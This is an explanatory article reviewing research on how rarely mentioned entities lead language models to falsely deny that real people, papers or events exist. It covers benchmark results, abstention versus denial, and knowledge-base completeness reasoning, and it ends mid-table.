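# How an Entity's Popularity in Training Data Affects Whether Language Models Deny That It Exists

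## What it means for a language model to deny that something exists

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and check claims. Sometimes a model makes a false denial, which means it states that a real person, paper, product or event does not exist when asked about it. Researchers have studied false denial less than fabrication, in which a model invents details, though both often occur because the training text contained little or nothing about the subject.

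Here, an entity is a particular named thing, such as a person, place, festival or research paper. Its popularity is the amount of text about it.

### How facts get into a model, and why most things are rare

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The program takes a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a passage, called the loss, is

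L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

and after each batch of passages an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, in the direction that lowers it. Nobody enters facts one at a time. If thousands of passages mention the Eiffel Tower together with Paris, the weights shift until "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower stands in". Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, use the term parametric knowledge for what a model holds in its weights, as opposed to text that it retrieves from elsewhere.

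Training reinforces rare facts only weakly. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the expected adjustment to a model on behalf of a fact f is proportional to p(f), the probability that f occurs in the training text. A fact mentioned a hundred thousand times is reinforced steadily, while one mentioned three times gets only three small adjustments, which later training on unrelated text can outweigh. Frequency therefore predicts recall, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports. However, a failure to recall a fact does not prove that it was missing from the training text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes facts that a model could no longer produce in answers but that still left a measurable trace in its probabilities.

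The weights also contain no list of entities. A database query for a missing entry returns zero rows, but a language model returns a continuation for any question and has no field that records that a name never appeared in training.

Most entities are rarely mentioned. Mentions roughly follow a power law, in which the entity at rank r gets about C/r^α mentions, where C and α are constants. If α = 1, the millionth entity gets a millionth as many mentions as the first. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how steep the drop is for titles in the film database IMDb. It ranks titles by number of votes and splits the ranking into three groups, each with a third of all the votes. The top group has 767 titles and the middle one has 4,113. The bottom group, usually called the long tail, has the remaining 7.5 million, over 99.9% of the total.

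Mentions in training text are distributed the same way. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) searched Dolma, a public training corpus of 11 terabytes, for entities from Wikidata, the free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. These figures understate the share of obscure entities, because IMDb and Wikidata list only what somebody thought worth cataloguing.

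### Four ways to measure popularity

The most direct measure of an entity's popularity is a count of its name in the training corpus. This requires the developer to have published the corpus, which rules out most commercial models. The count is also often inaccurate, because names can have other meanings and texts can refer to an entity without naming it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, had to filter out aliases such as "us" for the United States before counting mentions across 7.4 trillion tokens. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses sentences that mention only "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city.

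Entity linking deals with part of this. A linking program reads each mention in context and assigns it to an entry in a knowledge base, so researchers can count documents about the team separately from documents about the city. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) linked 2.1 terabytes of text for *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Of 300 such documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

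They counted pairs because, for rare facts, the number of documents with only one of the two entities did not track accuracy. A denial concerns a single entity, so the count for that entity alone may be more relevant to denial, but this is an inference. An entity linker also cannot assign a mention to an entity that has no entry, which matters for studying denial.

Wikipedia page views are far easier to obtain than counts of how often an entity appears in training data. Mallen and colleagues used them to estimate how often the web discusses an entity, partly because companies keep their training data private. But page views measure how often people read about an entity, not how often it appears in the text a model learns from. Mozafari and colleagues compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The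 average correlation was about 0.76 across all 2,000 of their entities, but only 0.10 among the rarest 200 of each type.

Some of that drop comes from the sampling. Mozafari and colleagues took only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities of each type, which raises the correlation over the whole set, while the narrower range within each group lowers it. Still, the correlation among the 200 most frequent was 0.41. The correlation of 0.81 for 525 concepts in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise comes from a wide range, from Wikipedia itself down to a video game with 49 mentions. Page views separate famous entities from obscure ones but give almost no guidance on which of two obscure entities appears more often in the model's training data.

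The fourth measure is the number of incoming links an entity has in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.31 between incoming links and frequency in Wikipedia text, and 0.24 between incoming links and page views. These correlations are weak, so an entity can rank high on one measure and low on another. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, page length and other statistics into a single score. This may reduce the effect of each statistic's quirks, but every statistic still depends on somebody having catalogued the entity.

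Studies that rely on these stand-ins can therefore compare broad bands, such as head and tail, but they are a poor basis for fine distinctions within the tail, where false denials are most likely.

### The possible responses

In a hypothetical example, a village called Ostrey has held a Herring Fair every September since 1987. The only written records of the fair are one page on the parish website and a few paragraphs in a county newspaper. A user asks a language model, "In which month does the Ostrey Herring Fair take place?" For comparison, in a second version of the example, Ostrey has never had a fair and the user has misremembered a name.

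| Response | Example | If the fair is real | If there is no such fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "In September." | Correct answer | Impossible, since no month is right; the same words are a fabrication |
| Fabrication | "In May, with a boat parade." | Invented details about a real event | Invented details about an invented event |
| Abstention | "I have no information about this fair." | Unhelpful, but nothing in it is false | True, though less useful than a denial |
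| Denial | "There is no Ostrey Herring Fair." | False denial | Correct denial |
| Substitution | "The Port Ellery Herring Festival is in June." | The date of a better-known event, which will mislead the user | The same date, which may convince the user that Ostrey has a fair |

A model with nothing about Ostrey in its weights has the same evidence in both columns and may produce the same sentence. Whether that sentence is a correct denial or a false one depends only on whether the village exists. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore judges a denial by whether the model had enough knowledge to support it, even when the denial happens to be true.

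Their example comes from the video game *Minecraft*, which added copper horse armor in 2025. When asked how many armor points the item gives, one model replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden horse armor. The correct number is 4. The reply contains a false denial, a wrong answer that follows from it, and the substitution of a different item.

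The switch was explicit in that model's answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, also describe silent substitution, where a model answers about a similar-looking term without indicating the change. They note that users are likely to overlook the substitution.

Researchers also have to label each entity as real or not real, which is harder than it looks. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones and treated a name as nonexistent if it had no exact match in Dolma. In a later check of 2,260 of the names, a model with web search flagged 4.6% as existing. Removing those did not change their findings, but the "not real" label still relies on a name's absence from a body of text, which is weak evidence of nonexistence whether a researcher or a language model relies on it.

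### "I cannot confirm this" and "this does not exist"

A model abstains when it says "I have no information about this fair." This statement is about the model's own knowledge, so it is true of an uninformed model whether or not Ostrey has a fair, and it leaves the user free to look elsewhere. A denial is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence that the fair does not exist. A gap in the training data provides that evidence only under the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is not recorded is false.

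Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, observe that texts rarely state what is not the case. Newspapers don't report, for example, that a village has no herring fair. If a model denies that the fair exists, its training data almost certainly didn't include a statement that it doesn't. At most, the data lacked any statement that it does.

Many evaluations nevertheless group the two claims together because their designers wanted to catch fabrication, which both responses avoid. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering, whether by admitting ignorance or by pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. *HALoGEN* (2025) detects abstention with a list of phrases that includes both "I'm not familiar with" and "There doesn't seem to be". Jung and Gonen's automated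 judge labels each response yes or no, and "yes" covers uncertainty, requests for context and complaints about the question.

Sun and colleagues sort answers into correct, wrong and missing, where "missing" means that the model wrote "unsure" or nothing. A reply that a real film does not exist would therefore count as wrong, just as an invented director or release date would. Benchmarks can thus disagree about whether the same reply is caution or hallucination.

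Thakur and colleagues label denials separately from abstentions. When they recounted denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieved documents held, but those about step-by-step reasoning and newer models changed. Some replies are hard to label even with separate categories, because models often hedge first and then deny ("I have no record of this fair; it does not exist"). Most disagreements between their automated judge and human annotators were over such replies.

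### Questions that ask and questions that presuppose

The question "Does the Ostrey Herring Fair exist?" is explicitly about existence, while "In which month does it take place?" assumes that the fair exists. Linguists call such a background assumption a presupposition. Kim and colleagues follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that a phrase such as "the current monarch of France" presupposes that there is exactly one such person. A presupposition remains when the sentence is negated, so "the fair does not take place in May" still implies that there is a fair.

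A model can easily deny that something exists when asked the open question, because "no" is one of two direct answers. Denial is more awkward with the second question because the model has to contradict the user, and if it goes along with the question, it has to name a month. Researchers who measure how often models deny real things therefore need to report which form they used. Jung and Gonen used both, with prompts such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" and "Where was 'X' discovered?"

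A question that presupposes something exists is also weak evidence that it does. Somebody who asks for the month of a village fair has probably seen a poster or heard a neighbour mention it. But people do presuppose falsehoods. *CREPE* (2022) reports false presuppositions in 25% of online-forum questions, so a model that never objected would often mislead. Objecting only on good grounds is difficult, and some methods give the model no way to express uncertainty. One prompt in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tells a model to output "Yes" if a question contains false assumptions and "No" otherwise, with no separate label for an assumption that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

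### Why the error is easy to miss

A false denial is harder for a reader to catch than a fabrication because it contains no date or name to check. If a model invents a May boat parade in Ostrey, anyone who goes to see it will discover the error. A false denial also sounds like the careful scepticism that people want from a system known for making things up, and someone who believes it has no reason to keep looking.

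A test made up only of invented things cannot show whether a model also denies that real things exist. A program that answered every question in PhantomBench with "no such thing exists" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked the same models about real concepts, and found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

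The risk grows when no person reads the reply. A *Minecraft* player may know that copper horse armor was just added to the game, but, as Thakur and colleagues point out, a software agent that receives the answer may not notice that the denial lacks support. Developers also use models to check the references in a manuscript or grade another system's answers. A false denial then discredits someone else's work, and the author of a little-read paper can be accused of inventing it.

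## How often an entity appears in training text and how well models recall it

The most direct evidence that frequency in training text predicts recall comes from older models whose training text is public. Current models recall far more facts, and a 2026 study suggests that many of the rare facts they miss are stored in their weights but hard to retrieve.

### Document counts and accuracy

To compare training text with accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both an entity from a question and an entity from its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They ran their entity linker on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections. For each question, they kept the most common entity among the accepted answers and the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it.

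The study excluded every question with a count of zero because a linking error was the most likely explanation. It therefore has no figures for facts that never appeared in the training text, where one would most expect false denials.

They tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and showed each model four solved examples before every question. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the document count was around 10, and over 55% when it was around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

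To check whether models do worse on rare facts simply because the questions are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not harder to understand.

A retraining experiment supports the view that seeing more relevant documents causes better recall. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It also had 30% fewer training steps, but Kandpal and colleagues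 report that this made it only slightly worse overall. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, so the experiment shows little about the rarest facts.

Larger models recalled rare facts better, but accuracy improved slowly with size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.98). By extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15 for competitive accuracy. Both figures assume that only size changes, and both are extrapolated far beyond any model they tested.

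They did not expect much from additional web text either, because the number of documents relevant to each fact was similarly ranked across five training corpora, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Models from different developers therefore probably have many of the same gaps, in which case a second model's agreement that an entity doesn't exist adds little evidence.

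### Page views and retrieval

Mallen and colleagues wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would know the answer. For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, they built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions from Wikidata on 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the entity in the question.

The best version of GPT-3 they tested correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, while an open model with 6 billion parameters answered 15%. Larger models improved almost entirely on questions about popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues found steadier gains on rare facts, but both groups concluded that no model of a practical size would recall such facts well.

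For some relations, popularity made no difference. Models named the right country for obscure entities about as often as for famous ones, probably because they could guess the country from the entity's name. A correct answer about an obscure entity is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about it.

Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a search program finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. With one Wikipedia paragraph added, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities. Retrieval corrected GPT-3 on 17% of all questions but led it from a right answer to a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected and only 14% of those where it introduced an error. Retrieving only when an entity's popularity was below a threshold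 gave the best results.

### What a model writes when it cannot recall the answer

For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues generated 18,171 questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and from databases of films, books and academic work. They told 16 models to answer briefly and to write "unsure" when not confident. The table shows the results for two of them. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

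| Model and popularity band | Correct | Wrong | "Unsure" or empty | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 30% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2-70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2-70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Llama 2-70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

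GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B both recalled less as entities became rarer, but they differed in what they wrote in place of correct answers. GPT-4 wrote "unsure" much more often for obscure entities than for famous ones, and it gave wrong answers less often. Llama 2-70B wrote "unsure" at almost the same rate for both, so most of the correct answers it lost became wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how well a model assesses its own confidence, and suspect that it comes from training after pretraining. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained to follow instructions, left 28.2% of the questions unanswered and had an accuracy of 9.2%, compared with 1.3% and 14.4% for LLaMA-13B. Badhe and colleagues describe the same tendency in models trained on human feedback, which learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions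 because training penalizes wrong answers.

Changing the prompt can also make a model attempt many more answers, even when its weights stay the same. Sun and colleagues' prompt included one solved example. When they replaced it with an example of the same type as the question, ChatGPT's accuracy on tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%.

Because this scheme counts denials as wrong answers, GPT-4's 15.9% on tail entities could include many denials or none.

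### Recall and abstention in newer models

More recent benchmarks show the same split between what models recall and how readily they guess. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up an earlier set of short factual questions, mostly on niche subjects, and kept 1,000. The models had no search tools. The share of wrong answers below is the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly.

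| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |

Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, had fairly similar accuracy, but o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions. When it answered, it was right 54% of the time, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56%, though the two models answered different subsets of the questions.

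These accuracy figures are low partly because Haas and colleagues, when they had to choose among questions, favoured those that three leading models had all got wrong. The models in the table are also no longer current. With search tools, performance was nearly perfect.

The benchmark has no separate category for false denials. Its instructions to the automated grader give the example of a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The grader should mark "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect, just as it would a wrong name, and mark a reply saying the model cannot find any information as not attempted.

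Replies between these two are harder to grade. For example, when asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, a model replied that it was "unable to find" such a player in the major databases and suggested that he might not be primarily a professional footballer. The earlier grader marked such replies inconsistently, so Haas and colleagues added more examples of evasive answers to its instructions.

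Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, penalise wrong answers directly. They put 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software to 36 models, and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. Their score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

so an abstention neither gains nor loses anything. Only three models scored above zero, which means that a program that never answered would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. On the questions it did not get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew much less, with 16% correct, but its figure for wrong answers was only 26%.

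Models can also be too cautious. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small open models abstain on questions that have an answer. Llama-3-8B abstained on about 0.1% of them and Qwen3-8B on 36%, although the two models are about the same size. Qwen3-8B also abstained on every question designed to be unanswerable.

Most of these questions concern well-documented things. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, to make it likely that the models have seen the information. The test also leaves out yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the answers. Both choices make sense for measuring recall, but the test has no questions about whether something exists, and it excludes anything too obscure for Wikipedia, such as the Ostrey Herring Fair.

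### Missing from the weights, or hard to retrieve?

If a model fails to answer a question about a rare entity, either the fact is not in its weights or the question did not elicit it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart without access to the weights, by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles.

Each model first received the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing part. It then had to answer four questions without that context. Two asked for the fact in the same direction as the article, and two in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first show but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

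The model answered each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct, then

- a fact is *encoded* if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with context;
- a fact is *known* if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without context.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Rarity affected recall much more than it affected encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed fifth but only 63.3% from the least-viewed fifth.

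The definitions exaggerate the overall gap, because a model needs only one success to pass the encoding test but four to pass the recall test. This does not explain the difference between popular and unpopular articles, because the tests were the same for both. The 100 words of context might also let a model guess the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that were hard to guess.

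Calderon and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning before answering, which they call thinking. Models built for thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The gain was larger for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 20.1 percentage points on the least-viewed articles and 11.3 on the most-viewed. None of the facts required several steps of inference, so the most likely explanation is that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded.

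Other studies reach a similar conclusion by examining answers that a model ranks as likely but does not give. According to *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama 3-8B ranked the correct answer first for 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, but had it among its top five for 57.9%. For example, when the model wrongly named Seattle as the capital of Washington state, it still gave Olympia a high probability. However, five guesses are more likely than one to include the correct answer by chance, particularly when a question has few plausible answers. The study adds that allowing a model to answer "unsure" may suppress correct answers in which it has low confidence.

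*Inside-Out* (2025) compares scores computed from a model's internal states with scores based on its outputs. Across three models, the internal scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, and by this measure showed 40% more knowledge on average.

These results make the extrapolation to 10^18 parameters look far too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. They are much weaker evidence about the most obscure entities. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text, even its least-viewed articles, but an event with one page on a parish website may have left nothing in the weights to retrieve.

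The distinction suggests a practical test for false denial. If the facts are in the weights, more context or time to reason may help the model recall them and withdraw its denial, but if they are not, only an outside source can help. This is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues did not measure denials. They asked for short answers and excluded unattempted ones from their scores.

### Failures that do not follow popularity

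Models also fail on facts they can demonstrably recall. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines facts that Llama 2-7B-chat stated correctly with one wording of the prompt and got wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the expertise of the mathematician Isaac Barrow. When asked for his professional field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information", although the prompt had provided none.

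Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 such failures into wrong answers, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. The proportions were similar for subjects with fewer than 10,000 page views a year and those with more than a million. The model failed somewhat more often on rarer facts, but the correlation was weak. So a model can claim to lack information about a well-known person even if its training text covered that person well. However, the sample is small and comes from a single older model.

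Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) argue in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* that popularity itself causes problems. They reworded each PopQA question in ten ways and found that the quality of Llama 2's answers varied more for popular entities than for obscure ones. Some of this difference could be an artefact of the measure, because a model that gets a question about an obscure entity wrong in all ten wordings scores zero each time, which counts as no variation. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in their 13 models, though they compared only two phrasings of each question.

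### Which people and projects models recognise

Most of these studies test recall of a particular fact, but a denial usually concerns a whole entity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, came closer to measuring whether models recognise the entity itself. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, projects, events and other entities. They gave each model the name and a short description, such as a person's role and field, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. Another model then judged whether the reply contained at least one specific, correct fact that was not evident from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that passed this test.

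The score counts a reply of "unknown", an invented biography and a denial all as failures, so it shows which entities models are likely to fail on, but not how they fail. Differences between entities accounted for 56% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences between models for only 9%.

Things with distinctive names scored highest. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92 and open-source software projects 0.87, while working researchers averaged 0.40. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged only 0.12, and listed contributors to OpenAI's report on GPT-5 averaged 0.09. Creations outscored their creators in seven of ten pairs. For instance, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22.

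Achievement and usefulness predict recognition poorly. Among 603 researchers, citation counts and similar statistics explained only about a fifth of the variance in recognition. A website that tracked US visa appointments had close to a million users at its peak but scored 0.39, well below programming tools with far smaller audiences. Li and Shi attribute this to users telling one another what the site did without writing its name in places that end up in training text. Recognition also varied by location. Computer scientists at US universities averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Scores also differed between US universities, and some of those differences remained among researchers with similar citation counts.

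For 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, recognition depended more on peak attention than on how long attention lasted. Li and Shi measured attention by the daily views of each event's Wikipedia article. Peak attention explained 34% of the variance in recognition, and duration added less than five percentage points. They suggest that people write most of the documents about an event when interest peaks. If so, total page views may overstate how much text exists about an event that people still read about but have mostly stopped writing about.

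Li and Shi also tested whether models can report which names they recognise, by showing them pairs of names and asking which they knew better. The resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel recognised each name, but close to zero with the model's own record on names it had shown it knew.

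## When a missing record is good evidence that a thing does not exist

A missing record is better evidence that a thing does not exist when the source would be more likely to include it if it were real. A passenger can safely conclude that there is no 9:40 train if the railway timetable doesn't list one, but a reader can conclude very little from a county guidebook that doesn't mention the Ostrey Herring Fair, because guidebooks leave out most village fairs. Researchers who build databases have studied this problem for years, and their work gives a standard for judging when a language model's denial would be justified.

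### Open and closed worlds

A knowledge base stores statements, usually as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw). Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare an actual knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, which contains every true statement about its domain. They write σ for a selection, such as "all awards won by Marie Curie", and σ(K) for the statements in K that match it. The coverage of K for that selection is

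coverage = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|

where the bars mean "the number of". If Curie won 37 awards and K lists two of them, its coverage of her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%. K is complete for a selection when it contains everything that Kⁱ does.

Nobody has an ideal knowledge base, and for some subjects nobody could say what one should contain. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count. They therefore apply the idea of an ideal knowledge base only to things with clear definitions, such as members of the United Nations or mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country.

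The closed-world assumption, that whatever is not recorded is false, works for a company's list of its own employees or for the membership of a major sports league. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false. If a knowledge base doesn't list Curie as an Australian citizen, a closed-world system returns "no" when asked whether she was one, while an open-world system returns "unknown". Razniewski and colleagues consider both assumptions too extreme, because an open-world system can never return "no" and a closed-world system returns it even when nothing justifies it. Most large knowledge bases make the open-world assumption because they leave out a great deal, and even large citation databases lack some real papers.

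A partial-closed-world assumption treats some parts of K as closed and the rest as open. Completeness assertions can mark the closed parts by stating that K contains everything that matches a selection. Wikipedia has one for Argentinian Nobel laureates, and IMDb has them for the casts of some films. If K has a complete list of Curie's doctoral students and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, it follows logically that she did not supervise him. An assertion can also carry a date, such as "complete until 2023", in which case a missing entry is not evidence against a laureate or student from after that date.

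Where nobody has made such an assertion, a program can use the partial completeness assumption. Under this assumption, if K has at least one object for a subject and predicate, it has them all. If K lists one award for Curie, the program can conclude that she won no others, but if K lists no pets, she may or may not have had some. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) tested this on Wikidata in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*. The assumption was right for every record that listed a place of birth, since nobody has two. It was right for 88% of the records that listed a spouse, but for only 15% of those that listed a child.

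The partial completeness assumption applies only to subjects that K already contains. It may help a program decide whether Curie had another child, but not whether a person missing from K exists. To deny that Ostrey has a fair, one would need a completeness assertion about the fairs themselves, such as a council's list of every licensed event in the county. Nobody can make that assertion about a language model, because no one has a list of the things it has information about.

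### Are the records of well-known subjects complete?

Another rule of thumb is the Popularity Assumption, which holds that a knowledge base has complete records for well-known subjects. Razniewski and colleagues report that it has high precision but identifies few of the complete records. The original results from Galárraga and colleagues are more mixed. They counted an entity as popular if it was among the 5% with the most facts in the knowledge base. This measure matched completeness better than article length or incoming links did. The table shows some of their results for Wikidata.

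| Kind of fact | Complete records among all subjects | Complete records among popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Place of death | 81% | 97% |
| Director of a film | 68% | 95% |
| Place of birth | 36% | 90% |
| Mother | 1% | 12% |
| University attended | 82% | 57% |
| Child | 54% | 25% |
| Spouse | 40% | 29% |

Popular subjects had much more complete records for places of birth and film directors, but less complete ones for universities, children and spouses. The rule found no more than 9% of the complete records for any kind of fact. The percentages for popular subjects are rough, because Galárraga and colleagues sampled only 200 entities for each kind of fact and few of those could have been popular.

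The researchers' completeness check may explain part of the reversal. For facts such as children and spouses, they paid people to look for additional names on the first four pages that a web search returned, and counted the record as complete if none turned up. The record of someone barely mentioned on the web would therefore tend to pass, however many children that person had. The researchers themselves had to treat a missing record as evidence, and that evidence was probably weakest for the most obscure people.

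Rules for a particular kind of fact worked better than popularity. For example, a person in the class of living people in YAGO, another knowledge base, has no place of death to record. This is a good reason to answer "none", whether or not the person is famous.

### Estimating how many things are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a biologist who catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next day's catch have marks, the pond contains about 7/0.4, or 17, fish. In a knowledge base that volunteers edit, each edit can play the part of a catch. The Good–Turing estimate of the total number of real items is

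N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

Here D is the number of items in the knowledge base, n is the number of edits in a sample, and f₁ is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample. If most edits concern items that appear only once, there are probably many more items that nobody has added yet.

Suppose a register of fairs has 800 entries and volunteers make 500 edits in a year. If 100 of the fairs receive exactly one edit, the estimated total is 800/(1 − 0.2) = 1,000 fairs, so the register covers about 80% of them. If 400 fairs receive exactly one edit, the estimated total is 800/(1 − 0.8) = 4,000, and the register covers only about 20%. In the first case, a fair's absence from the register would be much stronger evidence that the fair does not exist.

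In experiments on Wikidata, this and related estimators approached the true total for five of eight classes. They can be badly wrong when a few items receive most of the attention. Suppose there are 100 famous fairs, which receive 90% of the edits, and 10,000 obscure ones, which share the rest. A sample of 500 edits would include nearly all the famous fairs, most of them several times, and about 50 of the obscure ones, mostly once each. A register that contained just those 150 fairs would have an f₁ of about 55, and the formula would estimate a total of around 170, when the true total is 10,100.

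The error arises because f₁/n estimates the chance that the next edit will concern a missing fair, not the share of fairs that are missing. That share is far larger if volunteers rarely write about obscure fairs. A knowledge base can therefore look nearly complete by this measure even though it lacks most of the long tail.

### How much a failure to recognise a name should count

Coverage can be turned into a probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose a user asks a model about a name. Let r be the probability that the model recognises the name if it belongs to a real thing, and assume for now that the model never recognises an invented name. It then fails to recognise an invented name with probability 1 and a real one with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

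odds of nonexistence afterwards = odds of nonexistence before × 1/(1 − r)

If 90% of the names that users ask about are real, the odds of nonexistence start at 1 to 9. With r = 0.95, the multiplier is 20, so the odds become 20 to 9 and the probability of nonexistence rises from 10% to about 69%. With r = 0.05, the multiplier is only about 1.05, and the probability rises to about 10.5%.

| r | Multiplier | Probability of nonexistence if 90% of names are real | Probability of nonexistence if 50% of names are real |
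|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 18.2% | 66.7% |
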